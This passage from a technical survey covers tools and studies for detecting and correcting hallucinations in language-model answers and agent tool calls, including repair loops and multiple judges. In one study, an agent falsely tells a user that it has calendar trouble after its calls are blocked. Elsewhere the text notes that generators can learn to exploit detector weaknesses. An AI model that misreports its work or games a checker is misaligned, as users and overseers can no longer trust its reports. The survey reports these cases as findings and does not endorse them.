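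A diagnosis can give the wrong cause or step for a particular run, while a fixed policy gives the wrong repair to every failure that isn't typical of its family. On AppWorld's normal tasks, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 93.5 percent with DARC and 79.2 percent with the generic advice. On the harder tasks, it completed 65.5 percent with DARC and 74.6 percent with the generic advice. The harder tasks may have had more varied failures, but Wang and colleagues don't test this, and they leave the routing of individual failures to future work.

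On multi-step questions, a system that applied the most commonly needed repair, the one for retriever errors, to every failure would fix about 14 percent of them, compared with 20 percent when each failure is diagnosed first. This is a rough estimate from Doctor-RAG's figures, and it assumes that the other failures would be repaired at the rates Jiao and colleagues measured after wrong diagnoses. A live system would probably gain at most those six percentage points from diagnosis, because the diagnosis model in Doctor-RAG had access to the correct answer.

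Diagnosing each case is easiest to justify for failures that a program can recognise without knowing the answer, such as an invalid tool call or a search that returns nothing. Sentry fixed 92.6 percent of invalid actions, but only 64.0 percent of cases where the agent was stuck and 70.2 percent of those with faulty reasoning. For failures that are harder to identify, a team could start with a fixed policy and add a separate repair only when tests without the answer key show that the system can choose it reliably.

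## Blocking an output, flagging it, or naming the error

Checks in live services are usually simpler than systems that diagnose a failed run. They examine the finished output once, return a verdict, and either apply a fixed response, such as blocking the output, or leave the next step to the application. If the verdict is only a score, the application can block the output, add a warning, or retry without guidance. If the verdict includes the faulty words and the evidence against them, the application can also request a specific correction.

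### HaluGate

The vLLM Semantic Router is an open-source program that sits between an application and several language models. It chooses a model for each request and can check the response on its way back. Its hallucination check, HaluGate, which vLLM announced in December 2025, consists of three small classifiers:

- The Sentinel reads the user's prompt and decides whether the response will need checking. "When was Einstein born?" needs a check, but "Write a poem about autumn" doesn't.
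- The Detector compares the response with the results of any tools the model called and, like LettuceDetect, marks the unsupported spans.
- The Explainer compares each flagged span with the evidence. It labels the span a contradiction (severity 4) or merely unsupported (severity 2), or drops the flag if the evidence does support the span.

In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool gives the construction dates as 1887–1889 and the height as 330 metres, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. The Detector flags both figures, and the Explainer labels them as contradictions.

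The Detector is fairly weak on its own, with an F1 of 59 percent. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The Explainer can remove false alarms, but it never receives the spans the Detector missed, so even a perfect Explainer would raise F1 only to about 69 percent. The announcement gives no figure for the whole pipeline. vLLM also tried a single model that sorted tokens into five classes, but its F1 was 21.7 percent. For models this small, finding an error and explaining it seem to work better as separate steps.

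Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, give the expected cost of checking a request as

cost = *C*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × (*C*<sub>D</sub> + *k* × *C*<sub>E</sub>)

where *s* is the share of prompts that need checking, *k* is the average number of flagged spans, and the three *C* terms are the costs of the Sentinel, the Detector and the Explainer. vLLM's median times are 12, 45 and 18 milliseconds. With one flagged span per response, running the last two stages on everything would take 63 milliseconds. If half the prompts need checking, the Sentinel lowers the average to 12 + 0.5 × 63 = 43.5 milliseconds. It saves time as long as fewer than about 81 percent of prompts need a check, and Liu, Chen and colleagues put the share at 40 to 60 percent.

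The announcement itself reports an efficiency gain of 72.2 percent when about 35 percent of prompts need no check, which is harder to explain. Skipping 35 percent of the checks saves 35 percent of their computation, unless the skipped requests have much longer contexts than the rest.

The formula also leaves out the effect of the Sentinel's mistakes. The Sentinel was right on 96.4 percent of validation prompts, but a response it wrongly exempts goes unchecked. It exempts requests for code by design. This avoids many false alarms, because several general detectors do little better than guessing on code, but a coding agent would need another check, such as running tests.

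### Four responses to a flag

An operator chooses what the router does when HaluGate flags a response:

| Setting | What the router does | What the receiving program can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Logs the result and sends the response unchanged | Nothing, because it doesn't learn of the flag |
| Header | Sends the response with the flagged spans and their severity in the HTTP headers | Choose an action itself |
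| Body | Puts a warning at the start of the response | Show the warning to a reader |
| Block | Returns an error instead of the response | Retry or escalate |

The header setting suits autonomous systems best, because a program could regenerate the response when the headers indicate a contradiction and search again when they indicate an unsupported span. HaluGate does neither itself. A program that ignores the headers accepts every response, as it would if HaluGate only logged its results. Logging is a useful starting point because a team can measure false alarms on its own traffic before it lets the router block anything.

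HaluGate also has a separate header for factual questions where no tool has returned evidence. It marks the response as unverified, which gives a program a clear reason to search. But this header doesn't appear if a tool returned evidence that lacks the answer. In the free-trial example, the retriever missed the rule on extensions, so HaluGate could at best label the guess about two extensions as unsupported.

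### Bedrock's grounding threshold and Microsoft's correction

Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models, has a check that gives each response two scores between 0 and 1. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the grounding score measures how well the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures how well the response answers the question. For example, if the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

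The developer sets a threshold for each of the two scores. If a response falls below either threshold, the service replaces it with a preset message or, if the developer has turned blocking off, only reports the result. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists what each result contains, which is the type of check, the score, the threshold, whether the response failed and whether the service blocked it. The result doesn't locate the error, so a program can retry but can't tell the model what to change.

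The right threshold also depends on the version of the check. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while the Standard version allows for them, so the same response can score differently. AWS advises teams to retest their thresholds when they switch versions. Teams can switch by accident, because an update request that omits the version setting returns a Standard check to Classic.

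Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns a yes-or-no verdict, a slower mode that explains which segments lack support, and an optional correction feature that rewrites the text. If the source names a patient Jane and the summary calls her Kevin, the service returns the summary with the name changed to "Jane". Microsoft's documentation still lists the correction feature, introduced in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), as a preview.

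Another of Microsoft's examples shows the danger of correcting an answer without checking whether the source is current. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers 5 percent. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", which drops the date and presents an old figure as current. A system should look for a newer source, or at least keep the date. Microsoft tells developers to supply current sources, but the correction step uses whatever sources it is given.

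### Findings that come with an action

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks return a type of finding instead of a score. They compare the answer with a policy, a set of formal rules that the service extracts from a document such as a staff handbook. They don't use retrieved passages.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave, and the model answers that the employee is eligible. Several language models translate this exchange into two premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). A solver then checks the claim against the rules and, in this case, proves it. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends an action for each of the seven possible findings:

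| Finding | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | Accept |
| Invalid | The claim breaks a rule | Regenerate, with the broken rule in the prompt |
| Satisfiable | The claim holds only under some conditions | Regenerate with the missing conditions, or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the user, then check the policy |
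| Translation ambiguous | The models translated the text differently | Ask the user |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the solver's limits | Split the text, or send a fallback message |
| No translations | The text doesn't match anything in the policy | Send the answer without this check, or use another one |

Asking the user is a different action from regenerating or replanning. If the employee hadn't mentioned any length of service, the claim would be satisfiable, and searching the handbook couldn't supply the missing fact. The finding includes one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and the application can use them to determine what to ask.

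The findings depend on how completely the policy states the rules. The rule on parental leave doesn't exclude anyone, so if the policy contained only that rule, a false claim that someone with six months' service is eligible would come out as satisfiable, not invalid. For the claim to come out as invalid, the policy would also need a rule that nobody else qualifies.

A valid finding covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS warns that a policy with no variable for forged documents might validate "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." When parts of the text are not translated, the service adds a "no translations" finding. AWS calls this finding a warning signal, but its sample code for combining findings ranks it as less serious than a valid finding. A program that used this code would therefore treat the partly checked answer as valid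 and send it.

These checks never block anything, so the application has to act on the findings. They can also fail to run without causing an error. If a developer calls a model through Bedrock and forgets to tag the text for checking, the request succeeds and the only sign that no check ran is a usage count of 0.

### The same detector with two error messages

AWS recommends passing details of an error back to the model, but its documentation doesn't measure how much the details help. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tested this at Samsung Research America by keeping the detector the same and changing only the message.

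Their agents call tools for a user, for example to book a flight. The error they study is an invented parameter, a value the user neither gave nor implied. If someone asks only to fly to Sydney and the agent fills in a date, the date is invented even if it suits the user. The evidence for checking a parameter is therefore the conversation rather than a set of documents.

The detector, called the Latent Critic, is an adapter, a small set of weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. While the model writes a tool call, the adapter processes the same tokens, but the system ignores its output. When the call is complete, the system appends a special marker, and the adapter writes that the call is fine, that the tool is wrong, or which parameter is ungrounded. During training, only the marker and the verdict count towards the loss, so the adapter learns to judge calls rather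 than write them. Including the call in the loss lowered detection accuracy by 8 percent, and removing the marker lowered it by 22 percent.

The adapter can use the model's internal state as well as its text, and it adds little delay because it runs alongside the model. In one set-up, it took 58 milliseconds per call, compared with 884 for a separate judge of similar size trained on the same examples. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the adapter had an AUROC of 0.966 for invented parameters, compared with 0.915 for the judge. It identified exactly the right parameters in 84 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for the judge.

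Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then ran 500 tasks similar to the training tasks under three conditions. The agent had no check, received a message that the system had blocked its call because of a hallucination, or received a message that also named the parameter.

| Measure | No check | Generic message | Parameter named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Sound calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
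| Executed parameters that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required parameters correctly executed | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

Blocking with a generic message made the agent safer but less useful, because the agent carried out fewer of the actions the user wanted. Naming the parameter in the message reversed nearly all of that loss. Agents that recovered also made fewer failed attempts first, an average of 1.06 compared with 1.47 under the generic message.

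False blocks probably fell because the message changed which calls the agent made next. The detector was the same in both conditions, so the message can't have made it more accurate on a given call. After a generic message, agents often guessed new values or changed correct parameters, and the detector probably made more mistakes on these later calls.

The overall benefit was modest. The 1.8-point difference in completed tasks is within the margin of error, and 63 percent of blocked runs never recovered even when the system named the parameter. In one failed run, a user asked for a meeting with Sarah and the agent invented the date, time and duration. After the system named all three, the agent asked about the day and time but guessed the duration again. When the system blocked that call too, the agent falsely told the user that it was having trouble with the calendar system.

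In another run, the agent made up a time for an alarm. When the system named that parameter as the error, the agent tried a different time instead of asking the user. The message didn't include an instruction to ask, and adding one would be an obvious next test.

### Unfamiliar tools

The results were weaker on 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools. Recovery rose from 20.0 to 29.3 percent when the message named the parameter, but false blocks fell only from 15.9 to 13.2 percent, a change well within the margin of error. Agents completed about 2 percent of the tasks in every condition. Only 27 percent of the failed runs contained an error the detector looks for, either an invented parameter or a wrong tool choice. Most of the others failed for reasons the Latent Critic doesn't address, such as malformed calls.

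Detection can also get worse on unfamiliar tools. The AUROC fell only to 0.925 with Qwen3-4B, but with a Llama-based agent it fell from 0.926 to 0.649, about the same as the separate judge's 0.630. A message that names the wrong parameter could lead an agent to change a correct value, so a team should measure how well the detector locates errors on the team's own tools before passing the detector's output to the agent.

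### Locating errors in prose

Errors in a tool call are easy to locate because the call has named fields. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh leave prose, which has no such fields, as an open problem. Their experiment therefore supports specific feedback for tool calls, but doesn't show how much such feedback would help a model rewrite an answer based on documents.

RT4CHART locates errors in prose. Besides a label for each claim, it returns the matching words in the answer and the relevant sentences from the evidence. A program could put the false claim about verification in the free-trial answer, along with the sentence that contradicts it, into a prompt for regeneration. No sentence contradicts the claim about priority email support, so the program would have to delete that claim or search for evidence.

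Locating an error is much harder than noticing that an answer contains one. Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to mark the hallucinated words. On RAGTruth++, the two were close at flagging whole answers, with F1 scores of 0.776 for RT4CHART and 0.727 for the prompt. When the marked words were compared with human annotations, RT4CHART scored 0.404 and the prompt scored 0.081.

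On the larger RAGTruth-Enhance set, RT4CHART found 59 percent of the hallucinated text, but only about 40 percent of the text it marked was hallucinated, because it often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. LettuceDetect found only 29 percent of the hallucinated text, though 73 percent of what it marked was hallucinated. If a model will use the marks to rewrite the answer, marking too much may do less harm than missing an error, as long as the model is also given the evidence and can keep what is correct.

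The matching evidence is less reliable than the example suggests. RT4CHART detected 41 percent of the answers with contradictions, and for those it returned about 59 percent of the text that refuted them, so only about a quarter of the refuting text would reach a prompt for regeneration. The test used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and a newer model might do better. The check costs about one US cent per answer, so a team could afford a stronger judge for important answers.

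Small changes in meaning are a particular problem. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Correcting this requires the exact figures, and telling the model only that its answer is unfaithful would help little. RT4CHART can also miss changes in certainty, such as an answer that states a possibility as fact.

### Correcting errors and finding the turn where they began

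In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) score models separately on detecting, locating and correcting errors. They built their benchmark, HALUCHECK, by having language models insert errors into factual texts and records of agent runs, so the correct wording and the position of each error are known. A tested model first decides whether there is an error. It must then mark and correct the wrong words in a text or, in an agent run, find the earliest faulty turn, where a repair should restart.

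The table gives English results for three of the 14 models. The correction rate counts only errors that the model had located.

| Model | Text: detection accuracy | Text: location F1 | Text: correction rate | Agent runs: detection accuracy | Agent runs: first faulty turn found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
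| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% | 66.6% | 65.3% |

Gemini corrected most of the errors it located, while Qwen3-8B corrected few. A small model might therefore be useful for flagging answers but unsuitable for correcting them. The text results don't apply directly to RAG because the models relied on their own knowledge, without source documents. When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen models web search results, detection, location and correction all improved.

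The agent results show that a model can be good at locating errors without reliably telling whether a run contains one. On the Chinese runs, 13 of the 14 models had a detection accuracy within five points of the 50 percent expected from guessing. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a detection accuracy of 46 percent, but it found the first faulty turn in 68 percent of the runs that contained an error, more than any other model. A system that used this model to choose restart points without a separate check for errors could discard good work from sound runs.

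Training on the benchmark didn't solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 5,000 pairs of sound and altered examples. The models improved on HALUCHECK and on outside tests of Chinese text, but got worse on outside tests of English text and agent runs. They may have learned to recognise how the errors were inserted, so a team that trains its own detector on artificial errors should test it on real ones.

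## Regenerating until the detector accepts

The simplest way to repair a rejected answer automatically is to generate another draft and run the detector again, repeating until it accepts one. GSAR does this in its middle tier, and coding agents do it with unit tests. The loop usually ends with an answer the detector accepts, but that answer may still be unsound, and on some questions it probably is.

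### Independent drafts

Suppose the model writes every draft from scratch, using the same evidence. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are sound, *t* the rate at which the detector passes sound drafts, and *f* the rate at which it passes unsound ones. A draft is then sound and accepted with probability *pt*, and unsound and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the detector rejects it and the loop starts again with the same probabilities. Whichever draft ends the loop, the chance that it is sound is

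*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of drafts doesn't appear in this formula, so generating more of them can't raise the fraction it gives. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of ending with a sound answer after at most *N* drafts is this fraction multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that the detector accepts a given draft. Extra drafts raise only the second factor, which is the chance that the detector accepts at least one of them. The table uses *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2.

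| Sound drafts (*p*) | Tries allowed | Ends with a sound answer | Ends with an unsound answer | Nothing accepted | Sound among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 26% | 53% | 21% | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

When *p* is 0, the evidence can't support any sound answer, for example because the retriever missed the rule on free-trial extensions. A single check would stop 80 percent of the guesses, but with up to five tries, a guess would get through 67 percent of the time.

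Misses do more damage in a loop than false alarms. After a false alarm the model can write another sound draft, but a miss ends the loop. The three judges that Liu and colleagues compared on RAGTruth had about the same balanced accuracy but would give very different results here:

| Judge | *t* | *f* | Sound among accepted, *p* = 0.6 | Sound among accepted, *p* = 0.1 | Accepted within five tries, *p* = 0 |
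|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.712 | 0.059 | 95% | 57% | 26% |
| jev | 0.856 | 0.206 | 86% | 32% | 68% |
| pplx | 0.968 | 0.315 | 82% | 25% | 85% |

GPT-6 Sol raises many false alarms, so using it would take an average of 2.2 drafts per accepted answer at *p* = 0.6, compared with 1.4 for pplx.

Errors also add up when each accepted answer feeds the next step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of steps. If each accepted step is wrong with probability *q*, a chain of *n* steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 13 percent per step, half of five-step chains would contain an error.

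### Later acceptances are less reliable

The formula holds for a single question with a fixed *p*. Across a mix of questions, a rejection is evidence that the question is hard, and on hard questions more of the accepted drafts are wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with easy and hard tasks, using values from tests of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. Llama writes correct code 87 percent of the time on easy tasks and 13 percent on hard ones, and 58 percent of the tasks are easy. Unit tests accept all correct code and a quarter of incorrect code. With these values, wrong programs make up 16 percent of those accepted on the first try, 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

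In the experiments, the researchers used a benchmark's standard tests as the detector and a larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. Again, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts rechecked accepted solutions.

Treating all questions as equally hard also exaggerates the benefit of retries. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solves a mathematics problem 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were that hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct solution 96 percent of the time. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

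### Drafts that respond to feedback

Most repair loops show the model its rejected draft and the detector's feedback, so the drafts are no longer independent. In the example with *p* = 0.6, a rejected draft has only a 16 percent chance of being sound. If revision fixes 30 percent of unsound drafts and makes 10 percent of sound ones unsound, the next draft is sound 39 percent of the time. If the detector accepts that draft, the chance that it is sound is 75 percent, compared with 87 percent for an accepted independent draft. If revision fixes 80 percent of unsound drafts instead, that chance rises to 95 percent. In this example, feedback does better than a fresh start only if revision fixes more than about 54 percent of unsound drafts.

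This calculation keeps *f* fixed, but feedback can raise it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) point out in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a generator that adapts to a detector's output can find drafts that exploit the detector's weaknesses. If this raised *f* from 0.2 to 0.5 and left *p* unchanged, the share of accepted answers that are sound would fall from 87 to 73 percent.

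The feedback can also be wrong. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study models that describe images, sound and video. If a model's input includes the faulty draft when it writes feedback, it may misinterpret the source to match the draft's errors and mark them as correct. To avoid this, they extract facts from the source and the draft separately, then compare the two lists. This should also be possible with documents, though they tested it mainly on other media.

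*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* measured how much damage repeated revision can do. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct. In the stress tests, the researchers deliberately gave the model unsuitable repair prompts. "Estimated gain" stops when another repair has no expected benefit. "Keep the best" runs the detector eight times on each draft and replaces the earlier draft only if the new one gets at least five more votes.

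| Setting | No repair | Always five repairs | Estimated gain | Keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress test | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, stress test | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Always making five repairs is harsher than stopping on acceptance, because it also rewrites answers the detector has passed. In the Qwen stress test, a loop that stopped once most votes were favourable ended with 69.0 percent correct, about the same as no repair. The detector therefore prevented most of the damage, but the repairs did not improve accuracy. In the Llama test, the detector barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, which also made the estimate of when to stop unreliable.

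### A correction loop checked by hand

Most studies of correction loops use the detector itself to measure the result. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, instead checked by hand every claim that the detector flagged on its first pass. They wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines. Of these questions, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for a fact. A practising internist reviewed and approved all 160.

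Unlike ordinary RAG, the system retrieves passages only to check the answer, which GPT-5.4 first writes from memory. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into claims and compares each guideline claim with the five closest passages. If a passage contradicts a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer and the system checks it again. The system allows at most three corrections. Masimov and colleagues ran this process three times under each of four retrieval settings, which gave 1,920 final answers.

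The first checks flagged 606 claims, of which only 284 were genuine errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 came from a different version of a guideline. The share of genuine errors ranged from 44.7 to 50.6 percent, depending on the retrieval setting. The best setting searched only the guideline section that the question came from, but a live system often wouldn't know which section that was.

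The loops ended without any flagged claim in 85.2 to 95.1 percent of cases, depending on the setting. To see what the corrections did, the researchers grouped repeated flags of the same claim and traced each group to the final answers.

| Outcome | Genuine errors | Correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong after rewriting | 4 | 15 |
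| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the limit | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

For every five errors the loop fixed, it turned about two correct claims into errors. The rewriting prompt probably contributed, because it gave GPT-5.4 the detector's one-sentence reason for each flag but not the passages. An ordinary RAG system, which gives the model the evidence when it rewrites, may do less harm.

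The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, of which 49 were genuine errors. Correction had introduced 17 of those errors, or 35 percent. The 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 answers, which gives the paper's headline figure of 1.7 percent of answers. That figure counts only errors that the detector was still flagging when the loop ended.

Errors that the detector accepted are probably much more common. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2 percent of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. There were about seven accepted claims per answer, so if the errors were spread at random, roughly one answer in five would contain at least one. Across the interval, that share ranges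 from about 5 to 40 percent of answers.

All five errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The loop reduced the errors the detector could detect nearly sixfold, from 284 claims to 49. Masimov and colleagues conclude that it reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end.

### Repairing answers that were already sound

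Unnecessary repairs are also common when the documents are available from the start. Mulakkayala and colleagues repaired 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged, using a second model to choose which claims to change. Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of these answers, but the system edited 83.5 percent of those 176. When it repaired answers by deleting doubtful claims, each edited answer lost an average of 2.7 claims. Some of these edits may have been correct, since RAGTruth's original labels miss many errors.

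Deletion also scored best on the detectors used to measure the result. According to the main judge, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 93.6 to 54.4 percent with deletion and to 65.2 percent with rewriting. But deletion kept only 64.3 percent of the text, compared with 80.1 percent for rewriting. Copying in a sentence from the source can also change the subject, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

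### Adding a second detector

A system can require two detectors to accept a draft. If both have *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 and their errors are independent, an accepted answer is sound 97 percent of the time at *p* = 0.6 and 69 percent at *p* = 0.1, compared with 87 and 33 percent for one detector. The figures for two detectors fall to 92 and 47 percent if the second passes half of the unsound drafts that the first accepts, and there is no gain over one detector if both make exactly the same mistakes.

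Real detectors share many mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and of correct ones from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. This is no improvement, because the acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 points. The same panel can help on one task and not on another, so a team has to test extra judges on its own questions.

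Choosing a judge from another model family makes shared mistakes less likely. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and that a checking model accepted more wrong answers the more similar it was to the model that wrote them. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing answers by agreement among models from different families beat having a single model judge its own candidates. The benchmarks tested reasoning and knowledge, not RAG.

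However, a different family doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers' findings and found an overlap of 52.2 percent within one model and still 37 to 46 percent between models. Even changing the kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that both kinds erred in the same places and combining them brought only small gains.

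Low agreement between judges doesn't prove that a second opinion is useful. Mulakkayala and colleagues used judges from three model families and found agreement between 0.072 and 0.481 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because Gemma flagged 97.7 percent of the answers that annotators had marked clean. Requiring Gemma's approval would make nearly every regeneration loop run to its limit.

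Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 906 of the detector's decisions again, and the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.505. Among accepted claims, the internist found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed but in only 2 of the other 89. Both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so this doesn't test a judge from a different model family.

The second judge can also reduce the number of correct claims that get rewritten, if the system rewrites only claims that both models reject. Of the 606 flagged claims, GPT-5.4 rejected 383, including 234 of the 284 genuine errors. Rewriting only those 383 would raise the share of rewritten claims that are genuine errors from 47 to 61 percent, but would leave 18 percent of the detected errors uncorrected. A cautious system could rewrite a claim when both judges reject it and escalate when they disagree.

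### Combining several runs

Repeating the whole process can reveal errors that one run misses. In the cardiology study, a single run found 35.6 to 41.2 percent of the 59 known errors, while three runs together found 71 to 80 percent. Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where missing an error matters. This would cost about five US cents per question, at their prices of about 1.7 cents per run.

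These figures overstate how much the detector itself varied, because each run began with a new answer and could flag only the errors in that answer. Three runs are therefore partly a way to find out which facts the model is unsure of, and a system still has to check whether the answer it plans to send contains an error flagged in another run.

Combining runs also adds false alarms. Across all runs and retrieval settings, the detector flagged 160 distinct claims, and 101 of them were not genuine errors. Agreement between settings helped to separate genuine errors from false alarms. Of the claims flagged in all four settings, 56.4 percent were genuine errors, compared with 26.0 percent of those flagged in only one. Requiring three of the four settings to agree found 64.4 percent of the errors, but half of the flags were still wrong.

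Comparing runs can miss a mistake that the model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates hallucinations that vary between samples from those that stay the same. Disagreement between samples detected the varying kind well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but its AUROCs for the stable kind were around or below chance, at 0.34 to 0.55. By the paper's own account, this gap is partly circular, since agreement also defines the two groups. It is still a practical limit for RAG, where a misleading passage may produce the same error in every run.

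### Limiting the number of retries

A retry limit makes accepted answers more reliable only because *p* differs between questions. The questions that use many retries are mostly those the model can't answer. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation were free. If errors were harmful enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

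In RAG, repeated rejections can also show when to stop regenerating and replan. Suppose 80 percent of questions have adequate evidence, with *p* = 0.6, and 20 percent have evidence that can't support any sound answer. With the same detector as before, the chance that the evidence is missing rises with each rejection:

| Rejected drafts | Chance that the evidence is missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
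| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 70% |

After two rejections, the more likely explanation is that the passages lack the needed evidence, and another draft from them would mainly create another chance for a detector error. The right limit on drafts depends on the resources a search uses and on how often evidence is missing, and a team can calculate it from a labelled sample.

Existing designs allow few corrections. *CyberCorrect* (2026) allows three, returns to the earlier version if a correction makes the errors more severe, and stops if the answer alternates between two versions. *SERC* (2026), a correction method for RAG, makes a single pass because its developers found that errors mostly affected only directly connected facts. In the cardiology study, the loops averaged 1.30 corrections. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models write longer outputs on the inputs they seldom get right,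 so stopping early can save a larger share of computing time than of drafts.

The detector's threshold should also depend on the limit on attempts. Iyengar tested this with agents that fix software bugs. With one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of solved bugs from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the agent could not try again after a false alarm. The best policy used no detector with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The share of solved bugs counts a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, so a system whose errors are harmful would need a stricter threshold even with one attempt.

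Hegazy and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a statistical rule that holds even if the generator adapts to the detector. The rule uses labelled past runs to estimate how much more probable the recent scores are for a correct draft than for an incorrect one. For example, a system might be allowed to return one draft within five rounds, with at most a 10 percent chance of returning a wrong one. If it spread that allowance evenly, each round would get 2 percent, and before calibration a draft would need a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50. A pass from the example's detector has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the system would return nothing. The full method lowers the required ratio as far as the labelled runs justify. Its guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. As with conformal filtering, a system that returns nothing always satisfies the guarantee. The researchers tested the method on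 protein design, where checking a candidate properly is expensive.

### Marking answers as degraded

When the system reaches its limit, it can abstain or send its last answer with a warning, as GSAR does. The cardiology results give some support for such a warning. Of the 76 claims still flagged at the end, 49 (64 percent) were errors, compared with 47 percent of those flagged at the start. The other 27 were correct, so a system that discarded every flagged answer would lose some good ones.

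A warning based only on the last verdict misses errors that the detector has accepted. An answer accepted after two rejections is less reliable than one accepted at once, so the history of the loop adds information. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a system that uses part of this history. One model defends an answer while another questions it, and the system marks the result as accepted only if some attempt passed without revision. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the final answers and leaves the result unmarked.

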